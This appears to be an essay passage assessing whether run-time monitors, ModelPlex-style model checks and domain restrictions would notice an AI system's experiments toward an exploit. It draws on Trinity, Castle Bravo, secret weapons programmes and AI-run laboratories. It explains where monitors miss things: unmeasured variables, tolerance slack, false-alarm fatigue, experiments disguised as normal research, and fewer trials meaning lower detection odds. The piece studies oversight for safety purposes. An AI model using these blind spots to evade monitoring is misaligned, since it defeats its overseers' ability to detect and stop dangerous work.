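The laboratory first planned a plutonium bomb similar in design to the uranium weapon. Its early measurements came from minute samples of plutonium made with a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group measured plutonium from a reactor and found a difference that ruled the plan out. The designers had correctly understood the physics of the cyclotron samples, but the bomb would use plutonium from a reactor. They had to adopt a much more difficult design, and they were unsure enough about it to insist on a full test.

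That test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Two months earlier, the team had exploded about 100 tons of ordinary explosive at the site to calibrate its instruments. Before Trinity, the physicists bet on the size of the explosion. Their guesses ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, chose 300 tons. The official estimate of the result was 21,000 tons. Leading physicists with all the programme's data thus disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred about a device they had designed. The bets were partly a joke and partly a hedge against disappointment, so they may exaggerate how uncertain the physicists were.

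The two bombs show that a full trial is sometimes unnecessary in a new physical regime, but not that all physical tests could have been skipped. The partial tests required reactors, large factories and scarce materials, and the programme was big enough for outsiders to notice signs of it. A superintelligence might have needed fewer measurements, but it could hardly have avoided the one that revealed the problem with reactor-made plutonium unless it had calculated the relevant nuclear property from theory, which nobody could do reliably at the time.

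Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, was far more powerful than predicted because its designers had treated one ingredient of the fuel as inert. They expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT. When they detonated the bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, the ingredient reacted and raised the yield to 15 million tons. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, one of whom died that September.

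The designers were experienced, since the United States had by then exploded dozens of nuclear devices. Their model left out a known kind of nuclear reaction, so the error, like Rowhammer, came from an omitted effect of known laws. They also made errors in the other direction. About five weeks later, another device in the same series produced roughly a tenth of the million tons that its designers had predicted.

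Both tests were failures of prediction for someone trying to produce a precise effect, but a safety guarantee has to treat them differently. The weak explosion stayed within any limit based on its predicted yield, while Bravo's yield was two and a half times the prediction. Bravo was a highly visible physical trial, but it revealed the unmodeled reaction only by causing the harm. Physicists could probably have found the reaction beforehand with a much smaller laboratory experiment, if they had known to look for it.

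## Whether a coarse-grained monitor would notice the experiments

A small laboratory experiment could have revealed the reaction that made Castle Bravo so powerful. The visibility argument holds only if a macroscale model registers experiments that small and overseers recognise what they mean before the exploit works.

### How a model can register what it does not represent

A model's failed predictions can reveal that something is missing from it, even though the model doesn't represent the missing thing, as happened when Newton's theory mispredicted Mercury's orbit. A world model can be useful in the same way if somebody keeps comparing its predictions with measurements. Suppose the heater on the gas tank described earlier runs for an hour and the pressure rises by 60 kilopascals, when the model allows at most 20. The model contains no chemistry, so it can't explain the rise, but the operators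 now know the model is wrong about this tank and can turn the heater off.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring AI systems at run time for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and disabling a system when such signs appear. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they also call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

Even a very small experiment can be detected if its result contradicts the monitor's prediction, but only if the monitor measures the variable that changed. Layzell's evolved radio would have surprised anyone who had modelled the circuit, but a model of the laboratory's power use and purchases would have stayed accurate throughout.

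Allowing for a wider range of behavior makes a proof safer but also makes a monitor less sensitive. If the model allows the pressure to rise by up to 20 kilopascals an hour and the heater raises it by 10, an unknown reaction could add another 8 without exceeding the limit. Developers can reduce this problem by using the wide range for verification and a narrower prediction of normal behavior for monitoring.

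### A monitor for a water tank

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive monitors from a safety proof and prove them correct. Its main example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller measures the water level x at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow f, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains. In the model, the level changes by the flow multiplied by the elapsed time. The controller may choose any flow between −1 and (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level. At the highest permitted flow, the level rises by at most m − x before the next measurement, so it never passes m.

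This proves that the tank in the model is safe. A real tank has valves that stick and pipes that disturb the flow, so ModelPlex adds three checks:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before the valves move | The chosen flow is in the permitted range |
| Model monitor | At each new measurement | The new level equals the old level plus flow multiplied by time |
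| Prediction monitor | Before the valves move | The tank stays safe until the next measurement even if the real flow differs from the model by a set amount |

If a check fails, a fallback covered by the proof takes over, for example by draining the tank. Nobody has to verify the ordinary controller, which could be a neural network. If the real flow can exceed the commanded flow by up to δ, the prediction monitor lowers the highest permitted flow to (m − x)/ε − δ.

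Mitsch and Platzer tested the controller and model monitors in a simulation of a water tank with a maximum level of 1 and a measurement every two seconds. Four seconds in, the controller chose too high a flow, and the controller monitor rejected it. At 12 seconds, water began to enter at 0.05 per second more than commanded, an effect the model did not contain. The controller monitor did not react because the command was acceptable. The model monitor detected the mismatch at the next measurement, after the extra water had raised the level by a tenth of the maximum. The fallback then kept the tank safe.

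The model monitor detected unmodeled physics without having to identify it, which is an advantage over a list of known dangers. The extra water could have come from rain, a faulty valve or something nobody had thought of. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that an older design called Simplex also switches from an experimental controller to a trusted one, but ModelPlex checks compliance with the whole model and not only the control decisions.

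Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible without a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. If water could enter at 1 unit per second more than commanded, even an empty tank could overflow between measurements. The developers have to supply this limit, and an effect they have never considered may exceed it.

Real measurements also never match a prediction exactly, so the model monitor has to tolerate small differences. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors observe only partly, but any allowance for sensor error also lets small real deviations pass. Suppose random variation changes each reading by about 0.01 and an unmodeled leak changes it by 0.001. No single check would reveal the leak. But the leak's total grows in proportion to the number of checks, while the sum of the random variations,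 if they are independent, grows only with the square root of that number. After 900 checks, or 30 minutes, the leak adds up to 0.9 and the random variation to about 0.3. A monitor that keeps a running total can therefore detect deviations that separate checks miss, if they last long enough.

Adding up readings doesn't help detect changes in a variable that nobody measures. For example, if water is slowly corroding the wall of a tank, every water-level reading will match the prediction until the wall leaks.

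Mitsch and Platzer also applied the method to models of cars, trains and a ground robot. The largest of these models had 16 variables and constants. A laboratory has far more, and much of what happens in it depends on people, whose behaviour equations can't predict as closely as they predict a water level.

### Staying within tested conditions

A domain restriction forbids the AI system from leaving the conditions in which the model is known to hold. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how this could work for a self-driving car. Its designers prove that it is safe in scenarios that specify conditions such as the weather and the behaviour of other road users. Monitors check that the car is still in one of these scenarios and hand control to a backup if it is about to leave them. The backup has fewer safety rules to satisfy and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

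They also suggest limiting how long a system may run before the verifier must reapprove it. If the approval lapses, the system shuts down or enters a safe mode. A time limit leaves less time for errors in the model to accumulate, and it would interrupt a long research programme even if no alarm had gone off.

Domain restrictions and monitors fail in different circumstances:

| Event | Domain restriction | Run-time monitor |
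|---|---|---|
| The system plans to build a particle accelerator | Forbids it in advance | Registers construction and power use |
| A valve admits more water than commanded | Does not prevent it | Detects it at the next reading, if the excess is larger than the slack |
| A program carries out Rowhammer | Permits it, unless a rule limits repeated access to one row | Misses it until a flipped bit changes something the monitor measures |
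| Water corrodes the tank wall | Permits it, unless a rule covers the water's chemistry | Misses it until the wall leaks |

Domain restrictions work best against unknown fundamental laws, because physicists know roughly which energies they have tested. Such restrictions are much harder to write for complex devices. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, each memory access is normal and only the repetition is unusual. Designers who did not know that repetition mattered would have had no reason to limit it.

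A combination of conditions can also be new even when each condition is familiar. If a model has 20 variables and divides each into ten ranges, there are 10²⁰ combinations, so a million tests would cover at most one in 10¹⁴. A rule that permitted only tested combinations would forbid almost everything, including most useful research. Permitting any combination of individually normal values would mean assuming that no untested combination behaves unexpectedly. The designers of memory chips missed Rowhammer because they made this assumption.

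### Small experiments in large facilities

Suppose an experiment draws 1 kilowatt in a facility that draws 100 megawatts. The experiment accounts for one part in 100,000 of the load. If the facility's hourly load normally varies by 1 per cent, or 1 megawatt, the experiment changes each reading by a thousandth of the normal variation.

Averaging the readings would take too long to reveal the experiment. The experiment would have to run for 9 million independent hourly readings, or more than a thousand years, to stand out at three times the remaining noise. If the operators divided the facility into 1,000 separately metered sections whose loads varied equally and independently, they would need 9,000 readings, or about a year, from the section containing the experiment. A meter on the bench could show the experiment immediately.

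Whether an experiment registers therefore depends partly on what the facility's operators choose to measure. If they metered every bench and logged every instrument, many of the bench-scale searches and discoveries described earlier would register. But each additional meter makes the model less coarse, and the visibility argument was supposed to show that a coarse model is enough.

Better meters also record more ordinary work. Suppose one experiment in 100,000 is of concern, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of those but also 1 per cent of the others. Out of 10 million experiments, 100 are of concern, and the monitor flags 90 of them along with about 100,000 harmless ones. About one in 1,100 flagged experiments is therefore of concern.

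Such an alarm still makes the experiment about 90 times as likely to be of concern as it was before, which justifies a second look but not shutting down a laboratory. If a second check has the same error rates and independent errors, about one in 13 of the experiments flagged by both checks is of concern. However, only 81 per cent of the experiments of concern would be flagged by both, and a second reviewer who reads the same description as the first is unlikely to make independent errors. For half of a single monitor's alarms to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.0009 per cent.

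### How outsiders discovered secret programmes

Secret weapons programmes offer some evidence about what people can infer from coarse observations. These programmes were far larger than a bench experiment, but the people observing them had much less access than a laboratory's operators would have.

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside cause. After the German invasion, Flerov joined the air force and served near Voronezh, where he searched a university library for foreign reactions to the discovery. *An Early History of Heavy Water* reports that every scientist he knew to be working on fission had disappeared from the literature. Flerov concluded that the work had become secret because other countries were trying to build an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to leading scientists and officials,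 including Stalin.

Flerov was right, but it is less clear how much his letters mattered. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* cites Sergei Kaftanov, a senior wartime science official, who recalled that they were an essential factor in the decision to start a Soviet programme. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter addressed to him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet intelligence had in any case reported the British and American efforts soon after June 1941, as Högselius and Klüppelberg describe in *Bomb Geographies*.

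Flerov noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing fission research. A monitor can also detect that an activity has stopped if it has a good record of what is normal. But research can go quiet for many reasons. The war had interrupted Soviet fission research too, and a secret bomb programme was not the cause. Flerov also couldn't tell from the journals how far the foreign work had progressed.

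Kodak found evidence of the Trinity test in its packaging. Before the war, radium in recycled paper had spoiled some of Kodak's film, so the company had arranged for a mill in Indiana to make cardboard from carefully selected materials, according to ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)*. Film packed with board made on 6 August 1945 developed spots after about two weeks. The contamination gave off no alpha particles, which ruled out the usual natural sources. Its radiation halved roughly every 30 days, which matched cerium-141, a product of fission. Julian Webb, a Kodak physicist, concluded that fallout from a nuclear explosion had reached the river that supplied the mill, about 1,800 kilometres from the test site. He did not publish the finding until 1949.

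Kodak was watching for radium, but its film was also sensitive to fallout, so its monitoring caught something nobody had designed it to catch. However, the spots Webb explained came from a completed full-scale test, and they appeared after the existence of atomic bombs had become public knowledge.

Activities much larger than these experiments have stayed hidden for years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

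Iraq worked on enriching uranium through most of the 1980s while international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large programme that used electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the Second World War. Western intelligence agencies had known of some Iraqi nuclear purchases but had largely missed the programme.

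In both countries, the programme changed many coarse variables, including buildings, staff, equipment and electricity use. Observers could see some of these changes but did not understand them. The failures are therefore evidence mainly against the premise about recognition. An AI developer may find recognition easier, because it can inspect its own laboratories at any time and read every instrument's log. The record also omits any programme that nobody discovered, so it may understate how often secrecy succeeds.

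Outsiders found these programmes through changes in normal activity, physical traces that spread beyond the site, accidents, and people who talked. People were especially important because they could explain what the visible activity was for. A laboratory that an AI system runs with little human help has fewer such people. Detailed machine records could partly replace them, but somebody would have to interpret the records.

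### Laboratories run by AI systems

AI systems now choose experiments in real laboratories. Researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub used the Virtual Lab, a team of language-model agents, to design small antibodies against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. CRESt, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, searched for fuel-cell catalysts. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to reduce the cost of producing proteins outside living cells.

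| Project | Physical experiments | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual Lab (2025) | Tests of 92 designs | Set the aim, commented on the agents' work and carried out the tests |
| CRESt (2025) | About 3,500 electrochemical tests on more than 900 compositions | Set the aim and helped to correct problems |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo (2026) | More than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds | Prepared and loaded materials and oversaw the equipment |

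The numbers are not directly comparable, because mixing a few drops of liquid takes much less work than making and testing a catalyst. But experiments can quickly become too numerous for people to review in detail. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the 36,000 mixtures would need 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. In the Ginkgo project, software checked that the laboratory could physically carry out each design. Such a check does not assess what somebody could learn from the result.

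With a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the monitor imagined earlier would flag about 360 of the 36,000 mixtures. If one experiment in 100,000 were of concern, there would most likely be none among the 36,000. Reviewers could manage 360 alarms, but after hundreds of false ones they might stop reading carefully.

Stopping whenever a result contradicts the model is the simplest rule for a monitor, but it also works poorly for research. ModelPlex can drain a water tank after every mismatch because the tank should behave predictably. A laboratory exists partly to produce results nobody could predict, so it would make few discoveries if it stopped after every surprise. But surprises are also one of the best signs of unmodeled physics, which would be lost if the laboratory ignored them. A compromise would be to let the AI system continue with other work while people investigate the surprising result.

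*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* claims that the experiments would be too specific to pass as unrelated work, which is reasonable for nanomachines. A laboratory meant to make cheaper proteins would have no obvious need to test molecular gears. Overseers could ask how each experiment's result would help with the stated aim, and for some experiments there would be no good answer.

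The claim is much weaker for other exploits. The researchers who found Rowhammer's errors were studying memory reliability, so the experiments that revealed the weakness were the ones their stated purpose required and would have needed no disguise. Layzell's search for an oscillator produced a radio, so even a complete and honest statement of its purpose would not have warned anyone. An experiment can be specific to an exploit and still be a normal part of legitimate research on the same device.

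The essay's author claims only that the need for experiments would let operators delay nanobots by years, if they wanted to and had some cooperation from the rest of the world. The author expected automation to weaken this argument, and the projects at MIT and Ginkgo show that this automation has begun, although people still build the laboratories, supply them and choose their aims.

### Noticing an experiment before it succeeds

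Mitsch and Platzer consider a simpler monitor that raises an alarm when the water leaves its safe range, but reject it because the tank has already overflowed by then. Kodak's film and the anthrax cases in Sverdlovsk were alarms of this kind, since each revealed a programme through an event that overseers must prevent for the visibility argument to hold. Flerov inferred the existence of a bomb programme early enough, about three years before Trinity, but had no power to stop it. Inspectors reached Iraq's separators before the country had a bomb, but only after a war had given them access.

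The chance of noticing in time depends on how many trials the exploit needs. If a monitor has an independent 1 per cent chance of catching each trial, and overseers respond correctly, it catches at least one of n trials with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 11 per cent for the 12 experiments that were enough to find the reacting pair of compounds, 94 per cent for the 280 measurements that might characterise the cells and connections of Thompson's chip, and almost 100 per cent for the 250,000 trials of the original search. An AI system that needs fewer trials therefore saves time and is less likely to be caught.

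These figures overstate the chance of detecting a long search, because a monitor tends to miss similar trials for the same reason. All of Thompson's trials used the same desktop computer and drew about the same power. A monitor that could not distinguish one of them from ordinary computer use would probably have missed all 250,000.

Overseers also need time to respond. ModelPlex switches to its fallback automatically, but a person might take a day to review an alarm, during which a search like Layzell's could run more than 10 million further trials of eight milliseconds each. Overseers could prevent this by holding every flagged experiment until someone reviews it. A laboratory that ran 1,000 experiments a day with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would hold about ten a day, which is a modest burden.

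Putting experiments on hold does not help if the AI system needs no trials, because the exploit itself is then the first event that a monitor could detect. The monitor might still limit the harm if the effect built up slowly, as the extra water did in Mitsch and Platzer's tank, but not if the harm were complete before the next measurement.
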